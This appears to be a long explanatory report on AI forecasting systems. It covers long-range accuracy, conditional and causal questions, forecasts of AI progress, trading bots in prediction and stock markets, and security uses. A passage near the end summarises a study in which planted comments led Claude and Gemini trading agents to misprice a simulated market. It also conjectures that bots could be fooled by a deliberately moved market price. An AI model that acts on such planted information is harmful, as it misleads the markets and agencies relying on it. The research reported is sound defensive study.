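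Forecasters get little practice at long-range questions. ForecastBench's oldest forecasts date from July 2024, so by December 2026 nobody could score a forecast made more than about two and a half years ahead. Training has a similar limit. Mantic's first training questions all dated from after the model's training data ended, and none could cover more than about sixteen months. Training on ten-year questions in the same way would require a model whose knowledge stopped ten years ago.

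### Accuracy by time horizon

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that Brier scores aren't comparable between sets of questions with different base rates, which makes it hard to compare scores on short and long questions. In the example of the event with a 5% monthly chance, a forecaster who knew only the base rate would score 0.0475 on one-month questions and 0.248 on one-year questions, which is about five times worse for the same skill.

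Comparing different forecasters at the same length of time before the outcome is safer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets this way. Both became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several of the best models beat the market far in advance, but the market overtook them near the end because its prices reflected breaking news sooner. This is some evidence that language models are relatively good at longer ranges. But early prices may be easy to beat if few people have traded yet, and markets that resolve quickly can't show how models and markets compare when forecasting years ahead.

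In share-price forecasting, some models did worse at long range and others did better. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), two models trained for the task scored lower at long range than at short range, 43.7 against 49.3 for the smaller one and 52.3 against 56.4 for the larger. GLM-5.3, a Chinese general-purpose model, scored higher at long range, with 57.4 against 48.9. The larger trained model had the best overall score, so choosing a model by that score would have meant passing over GLM-5.3, which was better at long range.

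*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoided the wait for outcomes by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Language models read a report on a game at turn 60 and predicted what would happen later. On yes/no questions, nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. At the two longer distances, the models would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. They answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so they had understood the report.

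The best-known evidence about people is much older. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner reported that the experts in Tetlock's early study beat chance most easily on questions about the next year, and that their accuracy fell close to random guessing on questions three to five years ahead. Superforecasters may do better, but they earned the name mostly on questions that resolved within a year. Lee and colleagues also gave the Freeciv questions to ten members of the general public, whose combined forecast did no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Because the trial was small and used members of the public, it is weak evidence about skilled forecasters.

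### When better models make worse forecasts

More capable models usually forecast better, but Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an exception. When a quantity is growing faster and faster and the growth may suddenly stop, more capable models give worse long-range forecasts of its size. Merrill and colleagues asked each model for a range of values and compared its accuracy with its general ability. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models forecast better:

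| What the models forecast | Correlation between ability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| American measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| American measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| American house prices from December 2005, 3 years ahead | −0.67 |
| Simulated epidemic that grows ever faster, then declines | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, then a drop | +0.61 |

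The last two rows suggest the cause. A sudden drop alone didn't hurt the better models' forecasts, but a drop after accelerating growth did. These models detected the growth and extrapolated it, which put the top of their range far above the actual outcome. They were no worse at setting the bottom of the range.

Yes/no questions can hide this mistake. Suppose two models both give a 40% chance that weekly cases will exceed 2,000, but one gives a 10% chance of more than 10,000 and the other gives a 10% chance of more than a million. If the epidemic fades, both get the same Brier score on the yes/no question, even though the second forecast was a much worse guide for a hospital. ForecastBench still used only yes/no questions in 2025, so it couldn't have detected the difference.

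A forecasting bot would have more context and more room to reason than the models in most of these tests, which were given unlabelled numbers. When the models were told which country's Covid-19 cases they were forecasting, and from what date, the result reversed and more capable models did better, but the labels could have helped them remember the real epidemic. Labelling the data made no difference for episodes of hyperinflation. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

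### Will colds halve by 2040?

Scott Alexander's question about whether colds would be halved by 2040 has a longer time horizon than any of these tests. A project by Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections prompted it. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave a range of 5 to 10% because the wording was ambiguous.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes FutureSearch's reasoning, a chain of the kind described above. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research have failed. The project's plan put its products at least five to seven years away, which left little time for trials and approval. People might not bother with a regular nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The United States also doesn't routinely count colds, so a Yes is less likely because even if colds halved, it might be impossible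 to show it.

The agreement between the three forecasts shows that the reasoning is easy to reproduce, but forecasters who read the same published research can share the same wrong assumption. FutureSearch's system called the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose the chance of halving colds is 30% if AI greatly speeds up medicine and 2% if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of the speed-up, the answer is

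0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

With a 50% chance it is 16%. Three forecasters who all underestimated how fast AI would progress could agree closely and still all give forecasts half as high as they should be.

Even the outcome in 2040 will be weak evidence about whether 8% or 16% was the better forecast. If colds don't halve, a forecaster who said 8% will score only about 9 points better on Metaculus's scale than one who said 16%. It would take roughly fifty independent questions like this one to tell whether such events happen 8% or 16% of the time.

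### Conditional questions and causal questions

Conditional forecasts, such as the 30% and 2% in the colds example, are closer than plain forecasts to what a decision-maker wants to know. Alexander's example is a government that wants to know how mandatory Covid vaccination would affect deaths.

But a correct conditional forecast can still be bad advice, because the condition may be a sign of something else. Suppose voters tend to throw out the governing party when the economy is weak, and a weak economy often leads to a recession whoever wins. Here are 1,000 imagined elections, with invented numbers:

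| Economy before the election | Winner | Elections | Recession follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Opposition | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Weak | Governing party | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Strong | Opposition | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Strong | Governing party | 300 | 45 (15%) |
| **All** | **Opposition** | **600** | **220 (37%)** |
| **All** | **Governing party** | **400** | **105 (26%)** |

The right answer to "If the opposition wins, how likely is a recession?" is 37%, compared with 26% if the governing party wins. The figure is higher for the opposition because it wins mostly when the economy is already weak. In both weak and strong economies, a recession is less likely when the opposition wins, so a voter who saw only the overall figures could wrongly conclude that the opposition causes recessions.

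The voter wants to know the causal effect of the result, which is the difference it would make if everything else at the time of the election stayed the same. The economy was weak in half of the elections, so the causal answer gives equal weight to the figures for weak and strong economies. The chance of a recession is then 30% under the opposition and 37.5% under the governing party.

People at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI could build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones in roughly this way. Ten yes/no background facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster, but an AI could work through them all at a higher cost. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right facts. If the table had left out the state of the economy, splitting the elections by the weather or the candidates' ages wouldn't have corrected the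 answer.

FutureSearch already sells both kinds of forecast. Its conditional tool, described in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, forecasts an outcome with and without the condition, making the two forecasts together so that they stay consistent. For a choice the customer controls, such as how much to fund a project, a separate tool forecasts the result of each option as a causal question. FutureSearch tells customers that two nearly identical forecasts mean the condition doesn't matter. That is true if the forecasts are good, but an AI that gave the condition too little weight would also produce nearly identical forecasts.

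Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person, but expected a new test to give a better answer within a few months. Until then, it isn't safe to assume that the Cup results carry over to products such as Mantic's 50 scenarios for the S&P 500.

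### Replaying a game with one change

In Freeciv, unlike in real life, a researcher can go back to a saved game, change one thing and play on. Alexander describes how the institute uses the game to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Lee and colleagues had run two small trials by June 2026. In one they changed a civilization's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. They then asked models to forecast the changed game, sometimes telling them about the change and sometimes not.

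All nine models forecast better in both trials when told about the change, but their scores improved only slightly, by 0.013 to 0.062. A separate check with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that forecasts can still be poor with that knowledge. The model's Brier score was about 0.17 with no condition or an empty one, so the conditional wording alone didn't hurt its forecasts. When the condition was the real change of government, its score worsened to 0.360, well short of the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would earn.

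Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations, and two simple changes are too few to measure causal skill. They also propose replaying the same position many times with different random events. If something happened in 70 of 1,000 replays, a forecast of 7% would be almost exactly right. The colds forecast can never be checked this way. Replays would also separate the effect of a change from luck.

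It is unclear how much a game can show about the real world. Across 30 models, those that did better at Freeciv also tended to do better on ForecastBench's dataset questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. But Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while real governments and companies respond to one another in new ways. Alexander hopes that even if the game is easier to predict than the world, the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in both.

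### Forecasts of AI progress

Both human and AI forecasters have done poorly at predicting the progress of AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes, and only one had been solved when 2026 began. In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

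One surprise proves little, since 5% events do happen. But Todd lists many others that went the same way:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes 80% of software tasks that take people 3 hours | most forecasters | reached in April 2026 |
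| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them | superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most other people's. Forecasts about mathematics were even less accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a Millennium-type problem. Before the September result, the median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though that question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

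The errors have varied in size and direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on most of the other tests, but they expected 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the best result was 82%. Todd adds that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. Earlier generations were often too optimistic. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaking organisation, concluded from histories of the field that some of AI's founders in the 1950s and 1960s had expected human-level AI within a couple of decades.

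Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem to explain. Their view has some merit because the recent errors are closely related. If AI progressed faster than anyone had good reason to expect, forecasts of test scores, programming and revenue would all be too low, and the many misses would amount to one mistake.

Todd thinks there were also avoidable mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its old pace. Todd often chose a number halfway between the two outcomes. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low test score can rise once it starts doubling. A rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. After correcting both errors in late 2025, Todd forecast more accurately.

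This is the reverse of the mistake that Merrill and colleagues found in language models, which predicted that accelerating growth would continue when it didn't. Caution about the trend would have improved forecasts of the epidemics in that study but made the forecasts here worse. Nobody has a reliable rule for telling the two cases apart in advance, which is a large part of why long-range forecasting is hard.

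Forecasters made the 5% forecast in the summer of 2026, when the faster pace was well established, so trends alone don't explain it. Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by December 2027, partly because he believed that solving hard problems with known answers was very different from having new ideas. Forecasters may also have discounted what AI companies said about their own plans. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved one about twenty months later. Todd found that things AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

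Questions about AI are hard to define, but that probably doesn't explain why most of the recent forecasts were too low. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, and that writing them for AI takes a lot of work. Vague definitions should produce errors in both directions, though, and test scores and revenue are fairly clear measures.

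The Millennium Prize rules may explain some low forecasts about mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland discusses whether AI will solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only after it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally agree with it. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median superforecaster and median expert both gave about 20% for 2030.

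The rules do little to excuse the 5%, because the right forecast for winning the prize in 2026 would have been near zero. But they could make some other forecasters look better than they deserve. A two-year wait from September 2026 ends in September 2028, so Mayland's 2% for 2027 will almost certainly score well. The Clay Institute took seven years to accept the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved. If it takes as long this time, the 2030 question will also resolve No, and the forecasters who gave 20% will score better than Mayland, who gave 40%.

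## Effects on prediction markets, trading and security

Forecasters who trade find out whether they know more than the people they trade with much sooner than anyone can score a forecast about 2040. Bots already trade on prediction markets, and journalists and companies have compared AI forecasts with interest-rate markets, stock analysts and share prices. So far, there is stronger evidence that AI can beat analysts than that it can beat market prices.

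### How bots correct prices and use up their own profits

Suppose, as in the earlier trading example, that a bot correctly values a $1 contract at 70 cents and pays a 2-cent fee per contract. Sellers offer 1,000 contracts at 60 cents, another 1,000 at 61 cents, and so on. The bot gains on average from every contract priced at 67 cents or less, making 8 cents on each 60-cent contract and 1 cent on each 67-cent contract. If it buys them all, its expected profit is $360. Its purchases also raise the price to 68 cents, close to the true 70% chance.

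A second bot that makes the same forecast a minute later finds nothing worth buying. The sellers, who lost money on average, start asking for higher prices. If their cheapest offer on the next similar contract is 66 cents, even the fastest bot can expect to make only $30 from an equally good forecast.

The profit available from forecasting also seems to have shrunk in the stock market. *Profitability of Machine Learning Models in Forecasting the S&P 500 Index* tested fifteen models that predict the next day's movement from past trading data. Before trading costs, the best would have earned up to 24% a year more than their risk justified between 1970 and 1987, but only 9% between 1988 and 2024. Few people could have run such models in 1970, which may be why the profit was still available.

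A bot corrects prices only if it forecasts better than the traders who set them. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. On Polymarket, where they started four weeks later and could choose from every market, they lost 1.1% on average. The models could search the web and keep notes but had no specialised forecasting scaffold. The list of Kalshi markets they could trade included sports, weather and cryptocurrency.

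FutureSearch built a program that looks for mispriced Kalshi contracts. It skips sports and cryptocurrency, where specialists have better data, and anything insiders may already know, such as the winner of a reality show filmed in advance. Researching and forecasting each remaining question costs about 60 cents.

### Bots and people on Kalshi and Polymarket

*What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts Kalshi's trading volume at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly half of that was in parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all happen. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the summer's growth to sports. Pew Research Center found that politics had made up only 4% of Kalshi's volume and 32% of Polymarket's by April. Most of the money is therefore bet on subjects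 other than those in the Metaculus Cup.

Both exchanges allow automated trading. Polymarket doesn't label accounts as bots or humans, so outsiders have to guess from their behaviour. 0xinsider's *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans* does this with signs such as how quickly an account reacts and whether it trades at all hours:

| | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 880 | 9,702 |
| Total profit | $114 million | $129 million |
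| Total volume | $16.6 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Profit per account | about $130,000 | about $13,000 |
| Profit per $100 traded | 69 cents | 66 cents |

The last two rows can be calculated from the others. The bots made about ten times as much per account but almost the same per dollar traded, so their advantage came mainly from trading more. However, the sample can't represent all traders, because both groups in it made money, and gains and losses across all traders cancel out.

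ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reports on a University of Toronto study of 2.4 million Polymarket users in which 68.8% were losing money and the top 1% made 76.5% of all profits. Most of the losses may be small. Pew Research Center (2026) followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in May and June and found that the typical trader spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. About 7% gained more than $1,000, and 9% lost a similar amount. The busiest 11% of accounts made at least 1,000 trades, or 23 a day. Many of them were presumably automated.

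Bots threaten skilled human traders most, because the bots take the bargains those traders used to find. Casual traders may benefit, because when prices are accurate, someone who buys at random loses on average only the fee and the gap between buying and selling prices. But people who leave an offer open are at risk, because a bot can accept it seconds after news comes out, before they can withdraw it.

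Some of the automated competition comes from established finance. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi aggressively recruits quantitative trading firms and hedge funds as market makers, which stand ready to buy and sell, so ordinary users often trade against Wall Street firms. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* suggests that people still have more room for judgment in markets that resolve far in the future, but in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, language models did best against market prices well before the outcome and worst shortly before it.

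### Why the easiest markets to beat pay little

Prices are usually least accurate in markets where few people trade, but a bot can't make much money there. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether a trader who followed poll-based election models could have profited on Kalshi. In the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million, the trader would not have made money with any of the models. One model clearly beat the prices for individual House districts, whose contracts were six days old and drew less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts.

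In FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio*, a program tried to invest an imaginary $100,000 by comparing forecasts for 153 Kalshi markets with the offers available on 26 February 2026. It found 24 markets worth trading and aimed to put $4,167 into each, but it could buy the full amount in only eight, which left about half the money unspent.

The largest disagreement was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets in February. The forecast was 45% and the price was 6 cents. If the forecast was right, $4,167 invested at that price would have had an expected profit of about $27,000. The program found only $60 worth of contracts for sale, which cut the expected profit to about $390. With two days left in the month, such a large gap was more likely to come from a wrong launch count than from a mispriced contract.

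### Markets as a shared reference

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander argues that people value prediction markets for their accuracy and for providing a single answer that everyone can refer to. If a good AI forecaster can answer any question in minutes, the accuracy of markets will matter less, but the shared answer will matter more because different AIs may give different forecasts. A company or government might bias its system deliberately, or the training data might bias it by accident.

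Alexander thinks markets could settle such disputes. People could either trust the AI that wins the others' money or ignore individual AIs and use the market price. Cheap AI labour would also improve markets, since hundreds of agents could bet on a question that no human expert has time to study. Alexander expects this to reduce a price's error to the theoretical minimum.

That last claim depends on the agents making different mistakes. If N forecasters are equally good and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth

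N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of one model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 forecasters. Increasing the number to 40 didn't help. Across different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2. These were small models answering quiz questions without doing any research, so trading bots with their own data should do better.

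More capable models may not solve the problem. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining part was more similar among the more capable models. Even averaging an unlimited number of these models would leave about half of a single model's variation.

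A less convincing estimate comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. The paper defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. On events that happen half the time, the errors of two forecasters whose probabilities varied independently by about 20 percentage points would still have a correlation of 0.86. The 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models share avoidable mistakes.

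Bots also copy prices, including those set by other bots. One of FutureSearch's research agents looks up prediction market prices. Most AI entries on ForecastBench did worse than Dominus's market-price benchmark. Copying slows the correction of an error but doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose the price implies 50%, every bot's own research points to 70%, and each bot gives the price 90% of the weight. Each bot then forecasts 52%. If the price moves to 52% and the bots repeat the process, it reaches about 63% after ten rounds in total.

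A worse problem arises when bots treat a copied price as new evidence. If a mistaken trade moves the price on Polymarket and bots copy the change on Kalshi, the two exchanges appear to confirm each other. The more bots copy, the more a bot can earn by doing its own research, which limits the copying. But in a thin market, the possible profit may not cover the cost of even a cheap forecast.

Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts contain information that prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the hedge fund Bridgewater, found that its system was less accurate than prices in busy markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than prices alone. It is less certain that prices would reflect such information in a market full of AI traders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found that AI agents in an experimental prediction market had more trouble reasoning about one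 another as the setting became more complex, which made the market less efficient.

Prices can also differ between markets. In the presidential contests that *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* examined, someone who trusted Polymarket's prices and traded on Kalshi would have gained 73 cents per dollar on the national result. The same strategy lost money in the governors' races. One election is too little evidence to show which exchange is better, but anyone who wanted a single reference would have had to choose between them.

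Alexander's argument is strongest for busy markets on questions with clear outcomes. It doesn't work for a dispute about which of two candidates would be the better president, because no exchange could settle a contract on what the loser would have done in office.

### Interest rates

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test, published in July 2026, of how well an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The newspaper had the system forecast the outcomes of past meetings from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep out later information. It compared these forecasts with market expectations and with forecasts by Good Judgment's superforecasters. The AI matched the market but didn't beat it.

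A system that used the market's own forecast would be likely to tie with the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, its sources included Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities of a rate change.

The superforecasters did better than the market and the AI in September 2025. They stayed at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90% for a time. The longer record is better evidence than this one meeting. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times finding that its forecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. But the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so even the longer record covers few decisions.

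### Company earnings

Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, ran a test for Fortune on events that hadn't happened yet. Samaya, a financial AI company, forecast the earnings per share or revenue of 50 large companies that reported between 26 October and 5 November. It submitted each forecast at least a day in advance, and Roberts compared it with the average of analysts' forecasts from Bloomberg. Samaya was closer in 40 cases. Among them were these:

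| Company and measure | Samaya | Analysts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.52 billion | $34.77 billion | $34.31 billion |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.30 billion | $2.18 billion | $2.31 billion |
| UPS, earnings per share | $1.65 | $1.62 | $1.67 |
| Permian Resources, earnings per share | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 |

Samaya's system had one of its clearest losses to analysts on Yum Brands. It forecast earnings of $1.42 per share, analysts forecast $1.49, and the company reported $1.56. Maithra Raghu, Samaya's chief executive, says analysts tended to win on very large companies, about which there is much private research that the system hadn't seen.

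If Samaya and the analysts were equally good and the results were independent, Samaya would win at least 40 of 50 about once in 84,000 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the analysts' average is easy to beat. Large American companies usually report better earnings than analysts forecast, partly because executives encourage cautious estimates. When analysts say $1.00 and the company reports $1.06, any forecast between $1.00 and $1.12 is closer. A program that only learned to raise the analysts' figure slightly would often win.

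Investors know this too, so a forecaster can beat the analysts without beating the market. Suppose analysts forecast $1.00, an AI forecasts $1.06, and investors already expect $1.08. If the company reports $1.06, the AI was exactly right, but someone who bought the shares on its forecast would probably lose money because investors had expected more. Fortune's test compared forecasts with reported results, not with what investors expected.

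Bots don't always beat people, even on financial questions. Preseen won the Market Pulse contest in the second quarter, but a human forecaster, MarcosO, won it in the third with 1,457 points. FutureSearch's bot scored 1,363.

### The stock market

FutureSearch comes closest to claiming that it can beat market prices. In *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, it reports that on 5 August 2025 it forecast the long-term revenue, profit margins and shareholder payouts of every S&P 500 company. It then built a hypothetical portfolio that bought the shares that looked cheapest and bet against those that looked most expensive, balanced so that no industry dominated. One full analysis cost at least $10,000.

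FutureSearch reports that by May 2026 the portfolio had an annualized alpha of 21%, meaning it returned 21 percentage points a year more than its exposure to the market would explain. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe investment by how much returns vary, was a very high 3.1. The period was about 0.75 years, and multiplying the Sharpe ratio by the square root of that puts the result 2.7 standard errors above zero. A portfolio chosen without skill would do that well about once in 270 tries.

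The calculation is less impressive because an industry could easily try 270 portfolios, and companies are more likely to publish their successes. All the positions came from forecasts made on one day. If a single trend favoured the chosen shares over their rivals, hundreds of positions would gain together, and those gains would not count as separate successes. The portfolio held no real shares, so the result may leave out some costs of trading and of borrowing shares to bet against them.

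The forecasts cover many years of company finances, so nine months is too short to check them. The gains show that prices moved the right way, which could happen even if the long-term forecasts were wrong. FutureSearch no longer actively updates the tool. A new real-money portfolio each quarter, with all results published, would be much stronger evidence.

Tests on past data can produce even larger figures. Stanford's business school describes an AI analyst that adjusted fund managers' past portfolios and beat 93% of the managers between 1990 and 2020. It added $17.1 million per quarter, while the managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million. But anyone using it today would have to compete with others using such programs, which fund managers in 1990 didn't have to do.

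### Who uses AI forecasts in defence and intelligence

American intelligence agencies have funded forecasting research for years. Their research agency, IARPA, sponsored the tournament in which Tetlock's team identified superforecasters, and later ran a competition to combine human and machine forecasts. RAND, which does research for the US military and other clients, now has a Forecasting Initiative. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* quotes Nathan Manzotti, who has worked on AI for the Defense Department and other agencies, as saying forecasting is "everywhere". But his remark is about forecasting in general, and there is little public evidence that any defence or intelligence agency routinely relies on AI forecasting bots.

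Anthony Vassalo, co-director of RAND's initiative, told Time (quoted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours) that people would need months just to make first forecasts on all the topics and regions RAND follows. At FutureSearch's cost of 60 cents per question, a bot could update 500 forecasts every week for about $15,600 a year.

Wider coverage also brings more false alarms. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 situations, of which ten will become crises within a month. A system that flags 90% of the crises and 5% of the other situations will raise about 59 alerts, and analysts would still have to work out which nine are real.

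### Secret information and planted information

Trading on secret information is the best-documented danger. In January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket user won a large sum betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which raised suspicions of insider trading. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes such trading as widespread by August. When someone who knows about a planned strike buys contracts on it, the price rises, and anyone watching the market can guess that a strike is planned.

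Insiders' bets can leak secret information without AI, but AI could make the leak more useful to an enemy. A bot can watch thousands of markets and check each sudden price change against flight records and news. It would have to distinguish insiders' bets from those based on rumours and from large bets by ordinary gamblers. No government is publicly known to have done this.

Planted comments distorted prices in a simulated stock market. Ross and colleagues built the market and replaced random traders with Claude and Gemini models. When the models received sound information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. The researchers then gave each model eight comments per round claiming that the reported value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet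 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether the models followed instructions. The experiment left out informed traders who could have profited by correcting the price. Real bots read many sources, so an attacker would have to plant the same false story in enough of them.

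A cheaper attack might be to move a market price that bots treat as evidence. In FutureSearch's simulated portfolio, $60 bought every SpaceX contract on offer at an acceptable price. Someone willing to lose a similar sum could raise the price of a thinly traded contract about a war, and a poorly designed bot might report that the risk was growing. This is conjecture. Informed traders who noticed would also have a reason to sell, which would lower the price again.

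### Forecasts that change events, and rivals with the same tools

Vassalo says that forecasts help leaders change bad outcomes before they happen. A useful warning can therefore look like a mistake. Suppose a bot correctly gives a 40% chance of attack in ten cases, and the government's response lowers each chance to 10%. On average, one attack will happen instead of four, and the bot's forecasts will look too high. If a developer trained the next version on those outcomes, it would learn to give lower probabilities.

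A forecast could also make an event more likely. If one country learns that its neighbour's AI puts the chance of war at 60%, it may mobilise, which would give the neighbour a reason to mobilise too. There is no documented case of an AI forecast causing such a spiral. An agency could reduce both problems by asking for separate forecasts with and without its planned response, but AI forecasters have a much weaker record on causal questions like these.

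Rival governments can use the same commercial models, and Mantic trained its first forecaster from an OpenAI model that anyone can download. If an agency relied on a well-known system, a rival could ask it the same questions and learn roughly what forecasts the agency was getting. The rival could also test which false reports would change those forecasts before planting any. Private data and a mixture of models would make the agency's forecasts harder to copy, though mixing models would help less if their errors are as similar as Begin and colleagues found.

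## Forecasting companies and human forecasters after the win

An organisation can now spend less than the price of lunch on an AI forecast that competes with those of superforecasters. Until recently, getting a forecast as good as the best people could make meant hiring superforecasters or hoping that a prediction market already covered the question.

### What a client can buy

| Option | Price | Wait | Access |
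|---|---|---|---|
| Team of superforecasters | thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | weeks | by arrangement |
| FutureSearch, high effort | $2 to $5 per question | 5 to 10 minutes | open to anyone |
| FutureSearch, low effort | 25 cents to $3 per question | 3 to 5 minutes | open to anyone |
| Preseen | apparently unpublished | about 15 minutes | early access and a waiting list in July |
| General chatbot | an ordinary subscription, or free | minutes | open to anyone |

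The prices for human teams are Scott Alexander's estimates. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the cost at tens of thousands of dollars, while in November Alexander put it only in the thousands. Good Judgment lists no prices in *Forecasting Services* and asks customers to book a consultation. The company has a network of nearly 200 superforecasters and sells custom forecasts, training, and FutureFirst, a subscription that gives daily updates on questions of broad interest.

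FutureSearch's prices come from *Forecast*, its product documentation, as it stood in early December 2026. In September, the company offered new users $20 of free credit, enough for four to ten high-effort forecasts, and sold plans at $20 and $99 a month. In July, it was the only specialised AI forecaster Alexander knew of that was open to the public. Mantic sells to businesses and doesn't appear to publish a price.

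A $10,000 budget for a human team would buy at least 2,000 high-effort forecasts from FutureSearch, so people can reasonably ask it about matters that nobody would take to a team. One of FutureSearch's examples is an offer on a house in Melbourne listed at $575,000. For a buyer who could settle in 30 days, the system gave a 55% chance that the seller would accept $571,000 less $5,000, and a 66% chance for the full $571,000. The buyer can compare the options before choosing but can't check the comparison afterwards, because the seller will respond only to the offer the buyer makes.

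The product keeps every yes/no forecast between 3% and 97%, which matters to some clients. In July, FutureSearch's system gave Alexander a forecast of 1% for a US–China treaty on AI. Under this limit, the forecast would be 3%. An insurer pricing an event with a true chance of 0.5% would get a forecast six times the true chance.

### How long the startups' lead may last

In July, Alexander thought general chatbots were 9 to 12 months behind the specialised systems. By November, Alexander put the gap at about six months and expected ordinary models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. Both estimates are rough, so the change is only weak evidence that the gap has narrowed. Metaculus's estimate of nine months, based on its fall 2025 tournament, is within Alexander's July range.

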